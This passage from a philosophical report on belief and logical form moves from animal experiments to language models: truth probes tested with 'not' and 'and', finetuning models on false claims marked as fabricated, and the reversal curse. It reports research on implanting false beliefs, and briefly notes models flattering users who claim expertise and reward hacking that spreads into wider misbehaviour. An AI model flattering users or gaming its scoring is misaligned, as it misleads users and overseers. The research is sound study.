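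The timing in infants suggests that learning the word "no" produces the ability to rule out empty buckets, but it does not show this. Both may depend on something else that has developed. Griffin's success in the cup tasks makes it less likely that words are necessary, at least for those tasks. Carey, who helped test him, can accept this. She holds that a creature might succeed by updating mental models, without a mental symbol for "or", though she says the question remains open.

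In their reply to commentators, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the language of thought as a working hypothesis and leave the disputed cases to further experiments. Their original article also allows that there may be several languages of thought, in different species or even in one mind, that share only some of the six features. Animals could then have a language-like code without having "or". This protects the hypothesis from Carey's objection but makes it harder to test. Any test would depend mainly on the claim that the features cluster, which would be hard to defend if animals turned out to have separable parts and abstract categories but consistently lacked the connectives.

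Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also note that one could attach "or" and "not" to maps, or to symbols with no internal structure, which helps to separate this dispute from Madva's. A creature that did so could use the disjunctive syllogism, and its conclusions would depend on logical form, even though most of its thinking would be nothing like a language. So Carey could be right that animals don't think in sentences, and they could still satisfy Madva's condition. If they think in sentences that have subjects and predicates but no connectives, they would satisfy the condition only in Madva's broad sense.

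### What to say about an animal that fails

Suppose that better experiments confirm that most chimpanzees cannot use "or" or a general "not". Concluding that they have no beliefs would keep the condition simple but draw a strange boundary. On present results, the boundary might separate one orangutan from another, or Griffin from most other parrots, although they all look for food in much the same way. The conclusion would also leave us without a word for the state that a chimpanzee revises when it gets stronger evidence. We would have to say that the chimpanzee takes the food to be on the left, acts accordingly and changes its mind for good reasons, yet believes nothing about where the food is. Madva, who wants animals to have beliefs, cannot easily accept this conclusion.

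Anyone who concludes that an animal lacks beliefs because it failed a test must also assume that nothing else caused the failure. Griffin failed even the three-cup task when his foot was injured, but nobody would infer from this that he had temporarily lost his beliefs.

A second option is to require a weaker kind of sensitivity, where an animal's states need only combine according to which thing is where and what caused what. The chimpanzees who stopped trusting a rattle would probably qualify. This is the most natural choice for Madva, given how broadly he uses "logical form". But if he excludes perceptions by requiring beliefs to combine with one another in use, as he might for the dog at the crossroads, few of these experiments test for that, because most vary what the animal sees and record a single choice.

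The weaker standard also makes implicit attitudes harder to exclude. Kurdi and colleagues found that "not" can change the implicit attitude a person forms, which is more direct evidence of a response to negation than anyone has for a chimpanzee. If we relax the condition for chimpanzees, we need a reason not to relax it for implicit attitudes. A defender could say that the chimpanzee's state is used in further reasoning and the implicit attitude is not, but the experiments have not established either claim.

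Finally, one could drop Madva's condition and identify beliefs by how they respond to evidence and guide action. Chimpanzees would then have beliefs however they did on the four-cup task, and Carey and Quilty-Dunn would disagree only about how those beliefs are built. But if beliefs must respond to evidence, a dogmatist's firmest convictions don't count as beliefs. If they only need to guide action, the uncorrectable Madeleine believes that John is a mason, since she keeps asking him about it. Madva's condition gave a reason to deny that she believes this, and anyone who drops it needs a different reason to do so.

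## Looking for belief inside a language model: probes tested with "not" and "and"

Researchers have to judge what a chimpanzee believes from what it does, such as which cup it picks, but they can record every number a language model computes as it processes a sentence. They have searched these numbers for a signal that separates true sentences from false ones, and tested whether the signal reverses when they add "not" to a sentence.

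Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones, using plain examples such as "The city of Paris is in France". Classifiers trained on the middle of the model's processing also sorted negated statements and conjunctions correctly, but those trained on an earlier stage got negated statements almost exactly backwards. Classifiers from every stage did badly on statements that required counting.

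### From text to a probe

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates each word's list, drawing on the words before it. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per word at each layer.

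Training repeatedly adjusts the model to predict huge amounts of text better, without anyone entering facts by hand. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that this gives a model general knowledge, because such knowledge helps to predict the word after "Paris is the capital of".

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that reads a property such as truth from the activations. Researchers usually train one as follows:

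1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at its final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence.
3. They find a set of weights, one for each number, that makes the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. A formula turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

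The probe receives the model's activations, not the sentence. Its weights define a direction, called a truth direction, in the space of possible activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes learn the facts during their own training or get them from the model. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained parameters with random ones and compared how well probes worked on the two versions. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that a true statement gets a higher value than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised model and 1.0 on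 the trained one, so the information came from the model.

### Four standards for belief

Separating true statements from false ones is not enough to make a signal a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions that the model should be able to answer, the probe's readings should mostly be correct.
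- **Coherence.** The readings should be logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability. They should extend to compound sentences and stay the same when only the wording changes.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the signal, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces text.

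Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on it. For instance, there is little point in offering a model a bet, since it can't receive the winnings. They also argue that only predicting words doesn't rule out having beliefs, because a system can keep track of the truth as a means to something else. Humans, for example, believe many truths even though evolution favoured those who reproduced rather than those who believed truths.

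Coherence is the standard closest to form-sensitivity. A signal that gives opposite values to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" meets Madva's different-different condition for that pair. A signal that gives the same value to "Paris is in France and Proust was French" when its halves are swapped meets his same-similar condition. But coherence requires more than Madva's conditions. Readings of 0.95 for a statement and 0.30 for its negation differ enough for Madva, but they break the laws of probability because they add up to more than 1. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which share a meaning but arguably not a logical form.

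Accuracy, uniformity and use are different requirements from sensitivity to logical form. False beliefs are still beliefs, so Madva does not require accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because they want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well. They compare this requirement to Davidson's view that we can make sense of people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. They describe uniformity as a practical requirement, and allow that a model that tracked truth differently in different domains would have beliefs in some sense. Use is related to what this report calls sensitivity in use, but a signal could influence the text a model produces without combining with other information according to its logical form.

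### What "not" and "and" require

Burns and colleagues (2022) used coherence to find a truth direction without any labels. They gave a model yes-or-no questions, each once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", which amounts to a statement and its negation. They then searched for a direction on which the two get opposite values. Let p⁺ be the probe's value for the statement and p⁻ its value for the negation. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

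Loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the values is close to 0.

| Value for "Paris is in France" | Value for its negation | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
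| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.7225 | 0.81 | 1.5325 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The probe in the top row tracks something other than truth. It might be responding to the association between Paris and France, much as the uncorrectable Madeleine's disposition depends only on the pairing of "John" with "mason". The bottom two rows have the same loss even though one reverses true and false, so the method finds a direction without showing which end of it represents truth.

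For conjunction, "P and Q" may not get a higher value than either P or Q. It also may not get a lower value than the sum of the values of P and Q, minus 1. If P gets 0.9 and Q gets 0.8, "P and Q" must get between 0.7 and 0.8. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students broke the first rule when they judged Linda, so a single violation is weak evidence that a model lacks beliefs.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) sets out similar constraints for a model's answers rather than its activations, and adds one that connects "not" with "or". If a review must be positive, negative or neutral, then "it is not positive" and "it is negative or neutral" describe the same outcome and should get the same probability. *Beyond Calibration* also warns that systems look more coherent when they are more confident or have memorised more. A system that has separately memorised that a sentence is true and that its negation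 is false will assign them probabilities that add up to about 1, even if it never connects the two.

### The first failures with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements in an earlier paper, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. They also got unreliable readings from the method of Burns and colleagues when they rephrased sentences with negations, although that method had been designed around opposites.

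Marks and Tegmark (2023) had more success in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and tested them on sentences about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes were 97% accurate on both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a classifier that used only the wording, which scored 49%. Probes trained on plain and negated sentences about cities scored 96% and 99% on negated translation sentences, against 50% for wording alone, so the probes in both tests had evidently picked up more than the choice of words.

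But when Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it got 7% right on the smaller model and 55% on the larger one. The wording-only classifier got none right. Changing "larger" to "smaller" turns a true statement like "sixty is larger than fifty" into a false one, so a probe that had learned to respond only to the numbers would get every test statement wrong. The smaller model's probe came close to doing this.

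Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that such reversals occur because the model represents truth in two dimensions. Along a general direction, true sentences lie at one end and false ones at the other. Along the second, a sentence's position also depends on its polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. With simplified values, the pattern is as follows.

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
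|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +1 |

Both directions separate true affirmative sentences from false ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences may pick up either direction or a mixture. If it relies equally on both, their values cancel out for negated sentences and the probe does no better than chance. If it relies mainly on the polarity-dependent direction, it labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. That direction gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same value, as if the "not" were absent. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences solves the problem, because only the general direction then fits all the labels.

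### Early and late layers, weak and strong models

Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then became high in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about a third. After that, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions reflect a transition in the model's processing.

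The pattern loosely resembles the behavior of the people who first moved a cursor as if "not hot" were closer to "hot" and then corrected themselves. A probe on an early layer may detect a familiar pairing before the model has applied the "not", so the probe's failure there does not show that the model ignores negation.

Bao and colleagues compared eight versions of Llama. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five for Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six for the version of Llama-3.1-70B further trained to follow instructions. Any score above 0.5 counted as success, which is lenient, but the probes clearly did better on more capable models. All the models in these probing studies date from early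 2025 or before, and the trend suggests that the more capable models of 2026 would do better still.

Probes also generalize to compound sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements about cities could separate true conjunctions of two such statements from false ones. Bao and colleagues trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements, and found that they worked for "and" and "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes did clearly better with "and" on three topics, and Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

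These results are weaker evidence of sensitivity to "and" and "or" than they appear. Suppose the signal only counts the true parts, whichever word joins them. A conjunction of two truths then scores 2 and every false conjunction scores 1 or 0, so the probe ranks true conjunctions above false ones. It also ranks true disjunctions above false ones, because only the false ones score 0. Since AUROC measures only ranking, such a signal could get a perfect score on each set separately. A better test would join one truth and one falsehood, first with "and" and then with "or", and check whether the reading changes from false to true. This would vary the logical form while keeping the parts the same, as Madva's different-different condition requires.

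The same limitation applies to negation, though less seriously. A probe could rank negated statements correctly among themselves while giving nearly all of them values above 0.5. Its values for a statement and its negation would then add up to more than 1.

Poulis and colleagues found a clearer limit with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on these, and probes trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. "Exactly two of five" is shorthand for a long combination of "and", "or" and "not", so these failures are relevant to logical form. But Madva requires sensitivity only for thoughts that are not especially complex, and such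 a long combination may well be too complex.

### "If", and the order of a conjunction

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) extended probing to conditionals in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes classified statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. They then trained further probes on 6,750 sentences of the form "Given x, P", labelling each sentence "neither" if x was false and otherwise giving it the truth value of P.

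This is an easy test of "if". In seven of the nine combinations of values for x and P, the label is the same as the value of P, so a probe that ignored x would usually be right. Dies and colleagues then applied the probes only to cases where the model did not seem to reject x, and under their rules "Given x, P" always has the same value as P in those cases.

Dies and colleagues wanted to measure how well a belief survives alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable. The typical model's beliefs survived 88% of the statements they were tested against when the subject was where cities are, 74% when it was word definitions, and 71% when it was medical uses of drugs.

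The readings were almost never perfectly coherent, with at most 0.21% of pairs satisfying every constraint exactly. One constraint was that "Given x, P" may not have a higher probability of being true than P. Most readings were fairly close, however. The typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions. This is reasonably good by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which allows for degrees of coherence.

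Dies and colleagues also found that probes gave different estimates for "x and P" and "P and x", so they had to settle on one order. Swapping the halves of a conjunction is about the simplest case to which the same-similar condition applies. But Madva requires only that responses be similar enough, so how much this matters depends on how large the difference is. The difference might also come from the probe rather than the model.

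### Three explanations of a failed probe

If a probe gives a statement and its negation the same value, one possible explanation is that the model has no belief about the matter. Bao and colleagues favour a related explanation for the early failures, blaming the models more than the probes. They found that probe design made little difference with more capable models, and that even simple probes worked on the best one. They think weaker models do not represent truth consistently. But a model could be inconsistent and still have beliefs, as people can.

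The model may instead represent truth well while the probe has found the wrong feature. This could easily happen with a probe trained only on affirmative sentences, because those sentences can't distinguish Bürger's two directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including facts about fiction and statements of logic. Each probe worked on the other kinds, but the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, including these flattering answers, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had not found.

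A third possibility is that the model tracks truth, but not along a single direction. Ying and colleagues also found directions that carried information about only one kind of truth, which a search for a general direction would miss. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become more complex, which would make sense if the model first computes the truth of each part and then combines them. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that truth may be spread across a model in a way no linear probe can detect. This would not surprise dispositionalists, who do not think a belief has to be stored anywhere.

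Further tests can help decide between these explanations. Researchers can train a new probe on a wider range of sentences, look at other layers, or check whether the model's own answers distinguish a statement from its negation. In the counting task, the probe trained on five-city lists did fairly well, so the model contained some information about whether those statements were true that the other probes had not detected. As with the infant who searched the wrong bucket, it is too early to conclude that a model believes nothing until such tests have failed.

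### Coherence that comes from training

When a probe gives a statement and its negation opposite values, that is evidence of form-sensitivity only if the probe wasn't selected for doing so. Burns and colleagues chose their probe because it gave opposite values to the two statements in each training pair, so the opposite values on those pairs are almost no evidence about the model.

A high-dimensional space makes this worse. Llama-3.1-8B represents the final full stop with 4,096 numbers at each layer. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which sentence in each of 2,000 pairs to call "true". The probe has 4,096 weights and only 4,000 sets of activations to fit, so some direction will normally give every sentence called "true" a high value and its partner a low one. The resulting probe is perfectly coherent on those pairs, but its values reflect only the coin tosses.

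Testing the probe on new pairs would expose this trick, because the coin tosses don't carry over to them. But it would not rule out other features that behave like truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being believed by most Westerners and being true in some other possible world. A signal for truth in another world would also reverse with "not" and obey the rule for "and". It would be sensitive to logical form without being what the model believes, which is one reason Madva's condition can be necessary for belief but not sufficient.

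The labels used to train a probe can also make its readings coherent. A probe trained on labelled negated sentences has learned to reverse its reading at "not", and the conditional probes of Dies and colleagues learned from labels based on a rule for "if". The most informative experiments test probes on a logical word that was left out of their training. The middle-layer results of Poulis and colleagues are good evidence, at least about "not", because their probes were trained on sentences without "not" and still reversed in the right places.

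### Does the model use the signal?

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers change the model's activations and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along their direction, from "true" towards "false" or the reverse. According to Bao and colleagues, these shifts strongly affected the model's answers.

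Ying and colleagues found that shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised, on average, the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while shifting them along the general direction slightly lowered it. They suggest that the general direction may be just a combination of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model does. They also point out that the test contained only factual questions, which suited the specific directions better.

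If their suggestion is right, the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity does not meet the standard of use. It would be like the rings of Crane's tree, which carry information but don't guide what the tree does.

Dies and colleagues looked for a link between the readings and behaviour without changing any activations. They paired beliefs that the model held about equally strongly but that differed in stability, then had a user repeatedly disagree with it. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable belief, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. This suggests that the readings are related to the model's behaviour, though not that they cause it.

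None of these experiments tests whether the signal combines with other information according to logical form. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a hypothetical case that comes closer. Someone going out in the rain wants to stay dry and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers shifted its signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend something else, such as the newspaper. Researchers could then change the question so that the person does *not* want to stay dry. If the signal works like a belief, the same shift should now make the model more likely to recommend the umbrella. If the shift made the model less likely to recommend it in both cases, the signal would resemble a dislike of umbrellas more than a belief about them.

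## Language models trained on statements marked as false

Probes show how a trained language model handles "not". Researchers can also study how a model acquires a belief-like state by finetuning it, which means training it further on chosen texts. They train it on a made-up claim and vary how the texts present that claim. This gives them far more control over what the model learns than anyone has over what an infant or a chimpanzee learns.

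In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated varied documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

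They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, on each claim. To measure belief, they asked each copy 50 questions of four types and counted how often it answered as if the claim were true. Some questions challenged the model, to check whether it had only learned to repeat the claim.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
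| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

Finetuning raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points without the warnings and by 86.1 with them, so the warnings removed only about 4% of the effect. The stricter version gave a similar result. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model also came to assert the claims.

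The last row of the table shows that the model can understand the warnings, because it mostly rejects the story when it reads the documents, even though it comes to accept the story when it trains on them. When an infant goes back to an empty bucket, we cannot tell whether she failed to take in that it was empty or took it in and failed to use it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes part of what happens when a model reads a negation. Some components of the model, called attention heads, draw on words in the prompt that support a particular answer, and they give those words less weight when the prompt contains a negation.

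Other labels were no better than "false" at preventing belief. Mayne and colleagues marked documents as fiction, for instance, or gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. The smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every label they tried.

### Where the "not" stands

The belief rate was much lower when the "not" was inside the sentence. For two of the claims, Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that described the claim as a myth, in phrases such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

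The 7% came from documents about an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who was not a dentist. The model answered open questions by saying that he was not a dentist, but it sometimes filled a gap in a sentence about him with "dentist". The rate fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry. Apparently the model had linked the name with the profession just because they appeared together. In some experiments on implicit attitudes, people likewise seem to take account of a "not" in one kind of response and overlook it in another.

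Co-occurrence learning cannot explain the main result, because "Ed Sheeran" and "gold" appear together in both kinds of document. If only that pairing mattered, training on "did not win" would have produced the belief too. But this doesn't quite show that the learning process is sensitive to "not". Training on "Sheeran did not win" makes the model more likely to produce that whole sentence, including the "not". Training on a warning followed by "Sheeran won" makes the model more likely to produce "Sheeran won", and it can easily do so without the warning. A process that learned from each sentence separately would therefore get the first case right and the second wrong.

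This would also explain why corrections help, since a correction gives the model a rival sentence to learn, while a warning is only an instruction to disregard the original. When Mayne and colleagues added the true version of events, including that Noah Lyles won the race, the belief rate was 39.9%.

Similarly, in Gawronski's experiment, rejecting stereotypes increased bias but affirming their opposites reduced it. Naming Lyles is like affirming the opposite of a stereotype, and the warnings are like rejecting the stereotype. However, Gawronski measured automatic reactions, whereas the finetuned models accept the claim even when asked directly. People do not usually come to believe a story because they read that it was fabricated. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, but as far as Mayne and colleagues know, a warning cancels this effect, at least in the short term.

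### Two ways to learn the same documents

In finetuning, as in its original training, a model learns only to predict the next word, and nothing checks whether the document is true. The model could still learn to predict these documents well in two ways. It could learn that Sheeran won, or it could learn that texts with this sort of warning tell a story about Sheeran winning, and go on treating the story as false.

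Mayne and colleagues tested whether the second way was possible, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015:

1. They finetuned the smaller Qwen model on documents full of warnings, together with 150 questions about the claim and answers that did not accept it. The model kept denying the claim. It also learned to predict new documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the questions.
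2. They removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate quickly rose.

So the model could fit the documents without accepting the claim, but ordinary training still moves it towards acceptance. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards one solution among several that fit the data. They call their explanation partial because they do not know where the bias comes from.

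In a short experiment left out of the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, although it still trained on whole documents that asserted it. Presumably it could use the paragraph to predict the documents, so predicting them depended less on storing the claim.

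A denial can be evidence for what it denies. If a newspaper insists every day that a minister did not take a bribe, readers may start to wonder whether the minister did. But this hardly justifies the models' near-certainty that Sheeran is an Olympic champion. The same reasoning would also make "Sheeran did not win" evidence that he won, yet the models mostly learned that statement correctly.

A better objection is that models know Harry Potter is fictional, although their original training works much like finetuning. Mayne and colleagues reply that many texts say directly that Harry Potter is a series of books and films. They also report informally that when half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, the models came to reject the most outlandish claims. The effect may depend on how they finetuned the models, with a great many documents about one claim and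 changes to only a small set of added parameters, though it persisted when they varied the size of that set. A small attempt to teach a model what such warnings mean had mixed or negative results.

### Learning a fact in one direction

An earlier paper, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-3 almost never recalled newly learned facts in the reverse of the order used in training. The model was finetuned on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with each fact given in 30 wordings that all kept the same order. When the description came first in training, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the figures were 50.0% in the trained order and zero in reverse.

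Berglund and colleagues note that a model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt.

This looks like a failure of Madva's same-similar condition, which requires similar responses to thoughts that share a logical form. Berglund's descriptions each pick out one person, so both orders make the same claim, as Madeleine's two remarks about her granddaughter do. Swapping the two sides of an "is" does not always preserve the form, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "John is a mason" does not imply "Mason is a john".

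A model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that its state responds differently to two wordings, because the model may only be unable to retrieve the name. Berglund and colleagues therefore also used a more direct measure. After training the model on sentences that put the name first, they gave it the description and measured the probability it assigned to the right name. That probability was no higher than for a random name, so by this measure, learning a sentence gave no support to the same claim in reverse.

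Later models do better at reversing real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. When asked about facts it could reproduce in their original context, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason at length before answering shrank the gap from 9 points to 2.

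When Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model and were easier for nine. They conclude that the models have the facts in both directions but have trouble recalling them in one. On this reading, the state responds alike to the two wordings when the model is shown both, and the reversal curse is more like having a name on the tip of one's tongue. But the original training data may have included many of these facts in both orders, so the result does not show what the models learn from one order alone.

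The problem still appears in controlled experiments. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its accuracy was almost perfect with the training set in the prompt but near zero after finetuning, because it always favoured names it had been trained to produce. It did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has another way to conclude that eagles are birds, though perhaps only by association.

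Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason at length about facts it had learned by finetuning. The model could then suggest a name and check whether the description fitted. This raised its scores on strict reversals well above chance, but not close to its scores when the facts were in the prompt.

Researchers can also train models directly to reverse facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added copies of the training text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), ordinary finetuning gave an accuracy of 0.01 on reversals, but a model trained to reverse some memorised facts could also reverse new ones.

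*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that the reversal curse arises because a model represents a thing differently when it appears as a subject in the input than when the model predicts it as an object. Evans held that someone who can think of a thing at all can use that one ability in many thoughts. If the suggestion is right, a model that learns a fact in one direction has not fully acquired such an ability.

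### What an implanted fact can do

The experiments so far mostly concern formation, that is, which state the model ends up in. Others test what the state can do afterwards. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. One set of documents gave the usual temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the fact in three kinds of task:

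- A practical task to which the fact was relevant, such as writing software for a smart oven.
- A question about its consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- A rough estimate several steps removed from it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at that heat.

The models often used the false fact in all three, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Most of the more plausible false facts also persisted when the model was told in a prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, the finetuned models often argued back, citing details from their training documents. This suggests that the state is sensitive to logical form when the model uses it, because a model has to register that its opponent is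 denying a claim before it can defend that claim.

Results were less consistent for the least plausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, but a stricter probe could still distinguish all but the most plausible implanted claims from genuine knowledge.

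The tests are less conclusive about inference than they seem. Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications. A model that had read about hotter ovens wearing out would not need to infer it. Models trained on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required them to apply the fact. The varied documents may have spelled out implications that the models would otherwise have had to infer.

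Training a model on a claim can also change its answers much more than its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content and tested them on direct questions and on a game called Guess the Capital, in which factual answers led to a scored choice of card. The models gave the false answer to 95.8–100% of the direct questions. In the game, they made the choice that matched the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true content.

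*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another limit, which concerns reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and this can make it behave badly in other ways. Training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The result does not directly test inference, since a model could accept the documents and still pick up bad habits from reward hacking.

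The clearest evidence about whether models use what they learn comes from syllogisms, because the two premises can come from separate training documents. A model might learn from one document that dogs are mammals and from another that mammals are warm-blooded, and then have to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the real words with nonsense so that the model could not already know the answer. Models finetuned on the premises did worse than models given them in the prompt. The finetuned models did better than chance on some simple syllogisms, but the researchers suspect that they were partly following verbal patterns that happen to match valid inferences.

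Chaudhry and colleagues taught a model to reason at length about facts it had learned from finetuning. On some syllogisms, it then did almost as well as when all the information was in the prompt. The training also helped with a second set of facts that the model had never practised reasoning about. So a state acquired by finetuning can serve as a premise, at least when the model first recalls it in words.

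### Does the model secretly disagree?

A finetuned model may act as if the false fact is true without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output as the model produced an answer.

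The original model showed many such words when the answer relied on a false claim. A model finetuned on that claim did not show many, but it still did for false claims outside its training. This is evidence that the finetuned model was not internally marking the claim as false, although the method would miss disagreement in another form.

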